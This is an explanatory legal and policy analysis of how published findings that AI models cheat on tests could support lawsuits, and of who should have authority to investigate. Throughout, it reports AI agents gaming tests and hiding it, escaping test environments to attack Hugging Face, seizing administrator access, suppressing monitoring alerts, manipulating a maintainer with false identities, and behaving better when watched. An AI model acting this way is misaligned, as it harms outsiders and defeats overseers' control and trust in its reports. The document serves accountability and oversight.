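The False Claims Act applies when someone knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. Violators pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. There appears to be no False Claims Act case based on a finding that an AI model cheated.

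The model's cheating isn't fraud by itself, because the Act requires a person or company to have acted knowingly. The clearest case would be a developer that won a contract with a score it knew was inflated. A contractor that uses someone else's agent could also be liable. If it has read that the agent disables tests, and still certifies without checking that its software passed every test, the government could call that reckless.

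A published finding can also weaken such a case. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim despite actual knowledge that the supplier broke a requirement, the payment is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that reads METR's report, buys GPT-5.6 Sol anyway and keeps paying would struggle to argue later that cheating mattered to its decision. It could protect itself by asking the supplier about the finding in writing before the award and making the answer part of the contract.

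Publishing a finding can also hurt whistleblowers. Courts generally dismiss their suits if a federal report or the news media have already disclosed substantially the same allegations, unless the whistleblower is an original source of the information or the government objects to dismissal. A CAISI report that a model cheated probably wouldn't block a suit alleging that executives knew and lied about it, because the report would reveal the model's behaviour but not the fraud.

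## Can a finding support a lawsuit against the developer?

Contract claims depend on what the seller promised the buyer. A state, an investor or a stranger harmed by a model might also sue on other grounds, and would have to connect the model's behaviour to something the company did wrong. A cheating finding can supply part of that connection. The most important case so far is California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026.

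### California's suit against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Its caption cites general statutes on those two subjects, not SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" here means likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to deceive. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety.

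The complaint alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it kept such experiments under strict control. The state cites the models' cheating as evidence that these promises were false. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks", conceal their misbehaviour and attack third parties.

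Bonta makes these allegations "based on information and belief" and has yet to prove them. Many of the facts match what OpenAI or outside investigators had already reported:

| Allegation | Where the information seems to come from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used a message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues' report | Whether reasonable precautions would have prevented the attack |
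| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General's office | What counted as losing control, and how serious each case was |
| The models cheat and conceal it | METR and OpenAI both reported such behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether OpenAI's public statements hid the problem |
| Agents inside OpenAI suppressed monitoring alerts | A disclosure by OpenAI in October | Whether OpenAI knew of this before the July attack |

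OpenAI has a fairly good answer to the charge that it hid the cheating, because its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol repeated METR's finding. California may have a stronger claim based on OpenAI's promises about monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

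The parties may also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity itself and then told Hugging Face. If the report is right, OpenAI's monitoring did work, though it worked late.

Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply". The office says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, but not details of every incident OpenAI knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The lawsuit gives California another way to get the transcripts, since each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial.

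*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California wants an injunction, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the return of money that people and organisations lost. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and abate the nuisance.

The penalties depend mostly on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000. If it counted every misleading message that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more in penalties than the claim about unsafe testing, though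 an injunction restricting its research might matter more than either penalty.

The nuisance claim is less predictable. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Findings that OpenAI's models misbehaved could help prove that OpenAI also knew of a danger. But the lead paint was still on people's walls, whereas OpenAI can argue that the attack is over and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. California responds that similar incidents have since come to light.

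OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but if every major lab has identified the challenge, the attack looks more foreseeable.

No court appears to have ruled on any part of the case. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 23 November 2026) reports no step beyond the filing. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served, so OpenAI's formal response may not have been due by early December.

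### Can a developer blame the model?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI seven weeks before California did. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that much of LASST's account draws on OpenAI's technical report and on the independent investigation. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer without permission or causing such access.

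It will be hard to prove what OpenAI knew. LASST cites the investigators' finding that some agents recognised the attack as "out of scope and unethical", but what an agent wrote in its reasoning doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI knew. Events before the attack are more useful to LASST. It alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and that on 26 June they seized administrator control of the internal tool they used as a message board. LASST also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

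OpenAI can't defend itself simply by saying that the agents acted on their own. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The section still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did, but an earlier finding of similar behaviour is good evidence against this.

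LASST also has to show that it suffered a loss itself, even though the agents hacked a different organization, Hugging Face. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time can be enough. OpenAI could reply that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work. LASST wants an injunction, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

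### What a finding proves in a negligence case

To win damages for negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. A finding published before the harm can help show that the developer should have foreseen it. How much it helps depends on how closely the earlier cheating resembles the harm. GPT-5's downloading of Cybench walkthroughs gave little warning that a model might break into another company. OpenAI had much more warning from its security alert of 27 June, which led staff to agents that were misusing an internal server.

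Foreseeability isn't enough to prove breach, because a company doesn't have to prevent every harm it can imagine. A well-known American test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Courts rarely have exact figures, but suppose a developer could prevent a breakout by spending $2 million a year on better isolation, and a breakout would cause $50 million of damage. If the developer reasonably estimates the chance of a breakout at 1% a year, the expected annual loss is $500,000 and omitting the precaution is defensible. If a finding raises a reasonable estimate to 10%, the expected annual loss is $5 million and omitting it is careless. The finding changes only the estimated probability, so the claimant still needs evidence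 of what the precaution would have cost and whether it would have worked.

A court could still find that OpenAI breached its duty of care even if, as OpenAI replied, all the major labs face the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless, and held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that could have warned of a storm even though tugs did not yet generally carry them.

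The claimant also has to prove causation, which means identifying a precaution that would probably have stopped the harm. OpenAI had added protections shortly before the agents escaped. A claimant could argue that this shows the protections were inadequate, while OpenAI could argue that it suggests other reasonable protections would have failed too. A cheating rate from AISI's or METR's tests doesn't help to decide between these arguments.

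Many victims of cheating lose only money, and negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses couldn't recover income lost because of a gas leak, since they had no injury or property damage. A customer whose coding agent faked its bug fixes would usually face the same problem and have to sue for breach of contract instead. Hugging Face would have a better negligence claim because the agents interfered with its own systems.

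### Is a model that cheats a defective product?

Under strict product liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Suppose a company uses a coding agent to write software for an insulin pump. The agent can't get the code to pass a safety check, so it disables the check, much as o4-mini did on SWE-bench Verified, and reports that every test passed. The pump then gives a patient the wrong dose.

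In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the patient shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A finding that a rival's model cheats much less on the same tasks would suggest that a safer design was feasible. The patient might also cite the developer's improved model. California courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases, while the federal rules usually exclude it.

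A finding is even more useful for proving failure to warn. Under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), manufacturers must warn of risks they knew about or could have discovered using the best scientific knowledge of the time. Once METR or AISI has published a finding, the developer can hardly argue that the risk was unknowable. But the developer may already have given a warning. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in the system card, so the dispute would be over whether a passage in a long technical document adequately warned the people who use the agent.

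The patient would still need the log showing that the agent disabled this particular check. The developer would probably blame the pump's manufacturer for not testing medical software properly, and a jury could divide responsibility between the two companies.

US courts also haven't settled whether an AI model is a "product". *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a 14-year-old's suicide. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, before any trial, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the chatbot app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

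Courts will probably reach the question in other cases before anyone brings one about cheating. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California judge ordered that a group of lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for design defect, failure to warn and negligence. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT includes claims for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

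### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't clearly cover software. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale before the new rules applied, so a claim over that version would probably fall under the old ones. A substantial update might count as a new product, so which directive applies could depend on the exact version.

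Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. Hugging Face couldn't claim because it is a company. The injured patient could sue the pump's manufacturer, and could try to sue the coding agent's developer by arguing that the agent was itself defective.

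A finding would probably be most useful at the start of such a case. The patient first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, and a published finding about the same model, together with evidence that the pump malfunctioned, might be enough. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence where necessary and proportionate. The order could cover transcripts and an evaluator's private report. The court must protect trade secrets, but the developer couldn't refuse disclosure just because either it or the evaluator had promised the other confidentiality.

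The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules that are meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. In complex cases, if the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link despite the disclosure, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

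A finding of cheating alone doesn't meet any of these conditions. METR's and AISI's tests aren't mandatory safety rules, and neither is the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. But a finding that a model disables failing checks could help the patient show that a defect is likely. The developer could rebut the claim with a complete log showing that a human programmer disabled the check.

A published finding also weakens one of the developer's main defences. Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a developer can't protect itself by refusing to run tests or read other people's results.

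Great Britain keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product mainly as goods and doesn't clearly include stand-alone software. The patient's lawyers might therefore find it easier to sue the pump's manufacturer there.

### When does a score become a misleading claim?

A benchmark score is a specific factual claim, so a regulator can check it more easily than a boast such as "our smartest model yet". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This applies whether or not the company intended to mislead, and the company needs a reasonable basis for the claim before making it.

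The FTC's case against Workado is probably the closest precedent. In 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing showed 53% accuracy on general text. The resulting order forbids Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence. In another case that ended that year, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. It had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed like a human lawyer.

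The FTC has been less consistent on other AI cases. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, partly because the order burdened AI innovation. That case wasn't about a performance claim. According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC confirmed in September 2026 it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case based on a finding that a model cheated.

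Inflated benchmark scores differ slightly from Workado's claim because they can be literally true. Suppose a developer advertises that its model scored 80% on a coding test, and an audit then shows that the model looked up the fix in half of its successes. The score is accurate, but most readers would take it as a measure of the model's ability to fix bugs. The developer's position is much weaker if it has read the audit and still advertises the score without a caveat, as is also the case under SB 53's ban on misleading safety claims.

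A competitor could sue over the same advertisement under the federal Lanham Act. If the advertisement claims that tests prove something, the competitor can win by showing that the tests don't prove it, without showing that the claim is false. This rule suits cheating cases because an evaluator can often show that a score is invalid without knowing what the model could have scored honestly.

Investors have to prove more. In a typical US securities fraud case, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a misleading statement about something important, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence can't support a claim under the main anti-fraud rule, but half-truths can. A developer is therefore fairly safe under that rule if it says nothing about an evaluator's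 private report, but not if it quotes the score that the evaluator called invalid.

Reporting a finding privately to the developer's executives could create the best evidence of what they knew. A public finding is less useful to people who invest after it is published, because the developer can argue that they already had the information. US authorities have brought fraud cases over false claims about AI, but with much stronger evidence about the people involved than a finding that a model cheated provides. In 2025 they accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when human workers were doing so.

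### What changes when the company designs the cheat

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The cars ran their full pollution controls during tests and reduced them on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found unusually high road emissions in 2014. Regulators ran more tests and threatened not to approve the company's 2016 diesel models, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

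The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A separate settlement of up to $14.7 billion included an offer to buy back cars.

The Volkswagen case was easier to prove than a case over a model's unprompted cheating would be. Engineers had written the cheat, so investigators could find evidence of intent in the code and in employees' messages. The cars also had to pass the emissions test before Volkswagen could sell them in the United States, and the Clean Air Act specifically bans "defeat devices". Developers don't have to pass METR's or AISI's tests before they sell a model, and no comparable law bans a model that behaves better during tests.

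OpenBlock, which hid encrypted solutions in its agent, is the closest AI parallel to the Volkswagen case. A claimant could ask who added the solutions and what the company told customers about its ranking. But OpenBlock gamed a voluntary benchmark, so a claimant would have to rely on general laws against deception.

A model can also learn to behave better in tests without anyone designing it to. In peralice's experiment, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt described the environment as a benchmark. Volkswagen's cars also behaved better in tests, but there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic intended this difference. A developer would be closer to Volkswagen's position if it learned of such a difference and then misled regulators about it. Volkswagen's employees misled regulators for more than a year after the university's findings, and obstruction of justice was one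 of the company's felonies.

### When an evaluator's own test causes harm

An evaluator can also be the defendant. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in one of its cybersecurity tests targeted real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created several false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

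Nobody appears to have sued AISI. A negligence claim in England requires actual damage, so one would probably fail on the known facts. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' computers, AISI would have been in a much weaker position. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows people to sue the UK government for its employees' negligence, and AISI's own account would give them plenty of evidence:

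- AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- It hadn't told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or manipulating people.
- In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules.
- AISI accepts that it didn't revisit its decision on internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

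On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, OpenAI had also disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. That is some evidence that AISI should have foreseen the danger, although four days is a short time to review a testing programme. In AISI's favour, its settings were common practice among evaluators, and it stopped every run within an hour of the security alert on 28 July.

Anthropic might share the liability. AISI's counts imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since both models faced the same kind of test, a claimant could argue that the model's training mattered. But the runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts and material left by earlier agents. Anthropic could also reply that AISI controlled the test and had disabled the filters. An English court can divide the cost between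 two parties responsible for the same damage, but agreeing on the split beforehand in access agreements would be much simpler.

American evaluators are in a different legal position. METR has no special immunity, and California's bar on blaming an autonomous AI would probably apply to it because the bar also covers those who use one. For CAISI, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence suits against the federal government but excludes suits over many decisions that involve policy judgement. CAISI could argue that deciding how much internet access a security test needs is such a decision.

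An American victim might struggle to sue AISI in an American court. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had spied on a man's computer in Maryland, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. If AISI ran a test from Britain, the same problem would arise.

### Would liability discourage testing?

The early legal action against OpenAI gives developers some reason to publish less. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led a 15-state coalition that demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states warned in a letter, quoted by City & State PA (2026), that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws "based on facts already in the public record".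 OpenAI had supplied many of those facts. LASST then built much of its complaint on reports that OpenAI had written or invited. A company with a similar incident could reasonably conclude that inviting METR in would help the people who sue it.

This worry applies less to a developer's own tests than to voluntary disclosure. Developers need internal tests to build models that customers will buy, and ignorance is often a poor defence because failure-to-warn claims and the EU directive both consider what could have been discovered. A developer that stops testing may therefore still be liable for a problem it missed the chance to fix. Developers can also reduce the risk of a deception claim by describing their scores accurately.

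Some evidence from medicine suggests that disclosure doesn't have to increase litigation. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims may have been falling for other reasons, and a hospital dealing with one patient is in a very different position from a company facing a state attorney general. The programme also offered compensation, which publishing a technical report does not involve.

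American courts generally don't allow claimants to use later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so OpenAI can strengthen its safeguards without conceding that the old ones were careless. Legislators could go further and copy the rule for US air accidents. Parties to a damages suit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions on the cause of a crash, but they can usually use the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI incidents would let outside investigators discuss causes more freely while leaving the transcripts available to victims.

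Complete immunity for published findings would go too far, because a developer could prevent damaging evidence from being used against it by publishing it first, and people outside the company would bear the losses from its experiments. The case for limiting the liability of independent evaluators is stronger, since they are often small and their findings benefit everyone. The limit should apply only if they took reasonable containment measures, and insurance or public money should still compensate victims.

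AISI is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit. A court could use that advice to judge an evaluator that later leaves an internet connection open.

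## Who should have authority to make an official finding?

Nobody in the United States or Britain has legal authority to make an official finding that a model cheated. METR, AISI and CAISI publish conclusions that others may use or ignore. The European Commission can compel a developer to open its records. The table compares present practice with the three main alternatives. Licensed verifiers and a public investigator are still only proposals in the United States.

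| | Voluntary evaluation | Auditor under the White House Accord | Licensed private verifier | Public investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The developer | The developer | The developer, under a legal duty | A statute |
| Who pays | Mostly donors or taxpayers | The developer | The developer | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers |
| Who can block publication | Sometimes the developer, by contract | Probably the developer, since the auditor reports to its board | Depends on the licensing rules | Nobody, though a court may protect secrets |
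| Appeal | Comments on a draft | None announced | Probably to the licensing authority | A request to reconsider, and a court if the finding has legal effects |
| What follows | Voluntary fixes | The board oversees fixes | Possibly loss of a certificate | Recommendations or orders |

### Voluntary evaluation

Voluntary evaluation needs no new law, and it has produced most of the findings so far. The federal government relies on it too. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, under a framework the White House reviewed with four developers in August.

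The main objection is that the developer can end the arrangement at any time. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR wrote that its Frontier Risk Report pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have a conflict of interest. These ties matter less when a finding comes with a published transcript that readers can check.

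Evaluation also changes little if nobody has to act on the result. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who would add measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what evaluators find.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls operate as intended, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees all of this. The Accord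 creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
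- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. They may also start a month before the minimum standards exist, with only the company's own roadmap to check.

The Accord doesn't mention cheating on tests. The controls have to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* likewise refers to models that "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Accord clearly covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it probably doesn't cover GPT-5's downloading of Cybench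 walkthroughs unless the auditor reads "alignment" broadly.

The audit could still cover cheating indirectly. A company can't monitor a model's capabilities properly if cheating moves the estimate from 11 hours to over 270, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who asks whether capability monitoring works should therefore ask how the company finds and scores cheating runs. But the Accord doesn't appear to require the auditor to ask this or to publish the answer.

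Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or could exclude its worst risks from the audit. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company, which collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year.

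Good experimental evidence shows that the way auditors are paid matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and randomly rechecked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

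The six companies could copy this by paying into a fund from which a neutral body hires the auditors. Rechecks for cheating would be fairly cheap. Suppose a second team rereads 100 runs picked at random from those the auditor called honest. If 5% of all the runs called honest involved cheating, the team would have a better than 99% chance of reading at least one that did. If 1% did, the chance would be 63%.

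Random assignment works less well when auditors need months to learn how a company operates. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls such an arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the staff would reduce this risk, but the auditors would know less about the company.

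### Licensed private verifiers

A licensing law would let a public authority decide which private organisations may verify models, and revoke the licences of those that do it badly. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have authorised the Attorney General to approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. The bill does not appear to have become law.

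The best-developed federal version is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 after releasing an earlier draft. According to BillTrack50, large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large ones would also face continuing assessment by licensed "independent verification organizations". An under secretary at the Commerce Department would write the licensing rules, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The Act addresses catastrophic risk, so a verifier would deal with cheating mainly where it distorts a dangerous-capability test or shows that a model evades control.

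OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless both chambers pass it first.

Even licensed verifiers have a reason to be lenient if they compete for the business of the developers they assess. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. They were registered with the US government, but the issuers of mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Leniency does more harm when a certificate blocks lawsuits, because a verifier that misses cheating in a safety test would also leave the victims without a remedy.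 A legislature could reduce this danger by cancelling the defence whenever the developer knew, or should have known, that cheating had distorted a result the certificate relied on.

Another option is for a separate body to inspect the verifiers. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing* summarises a proposal for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. The proposal would also limit auditors' financial dependence on any one client and impose cooling-off periods on staff who move between auditor and client.

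The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warned in June 2026 that certified assessors and much of their methodology don't exist yet and will take years to build. If Congress overrides state AI laws before then, there could be a period with neither state rules nor working verifiers. This objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state rules on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Congress could address it by delaying the override until a set number of verifiers are licensed.

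Some industry leaders prefer a body run by the industry. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one, following a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that disciplines US stockbrokers under government supervision. Its appeals system would suit disputed cheating findings. A broker can appeal a hearing panel's decision to an internal appeals council, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally to a federal court.

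### A public investigator

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on developers to log incidents systematically and allow in-depth investigations of the worst ones. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause.

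To answer such questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears.

METR addressed this call to companies, but the Hugging Face investigation is a good argument for giving someone the legal power to compel access. OpenAI has written that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that the scope OpenAI had agreed with Wijk and colleagues for the investigation didn't cover what the agents did with that access. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer quotes, argued that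 the public evidence couldn't rule out that agents had set up lasting hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI, though he doubted that they had. An investigator with compulsory access could have looked into this without OpenAI's permission.

Cost is a fair objection. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits on one incident. Spending that much on each of the 44 incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report would cost about $17.6 million, excluding salaries. Most of those incidents need far less, so a public investigator should probably be required to investigate only when a model harms outsiders or tampers with the developer's monitoring, and should be free to choose which other incidents to investigate.

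METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have released a newer model. It suggests narrower early reports to establish the basic facts. AI incident investigators also have an advantage over air crash investigators because they can run the same model again, but only if the law requires developers to preserve the model, its environment and the transcripts after a serious incident.

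Developers would worry about leaks of weights, training data and trade secrets. A secure enclave, a protected computing environment that neither the developer nor the evaluator can inspect freely, could reduce that risk. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the software ran only after both parties had approved it. The design lets an evaluator approve code it can't read, because automatic checks confirm that the code can't send out the evaluator's secret prompts. The pilot fell short of this because the checks couldn't cover some of the proprietary code. An enclave also can't protect information that staff disclose in interviews, which would have to rely on ordinary confidentiality rules.

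A model could still behave differently for an investigator who has legal power. Transluce reported in August that frontier models adapt their answers to who the user appears to be, and tend to be more cautious with AI company employees, though the effects were small on average. Chiodo therefore wants to sample models' behavior when nothing suggests they are being watched, which a public investigator could do by demanding logs of ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. An investigator would need both these samples and evidence that can reveal problems in advance, with protection for customers' private data.

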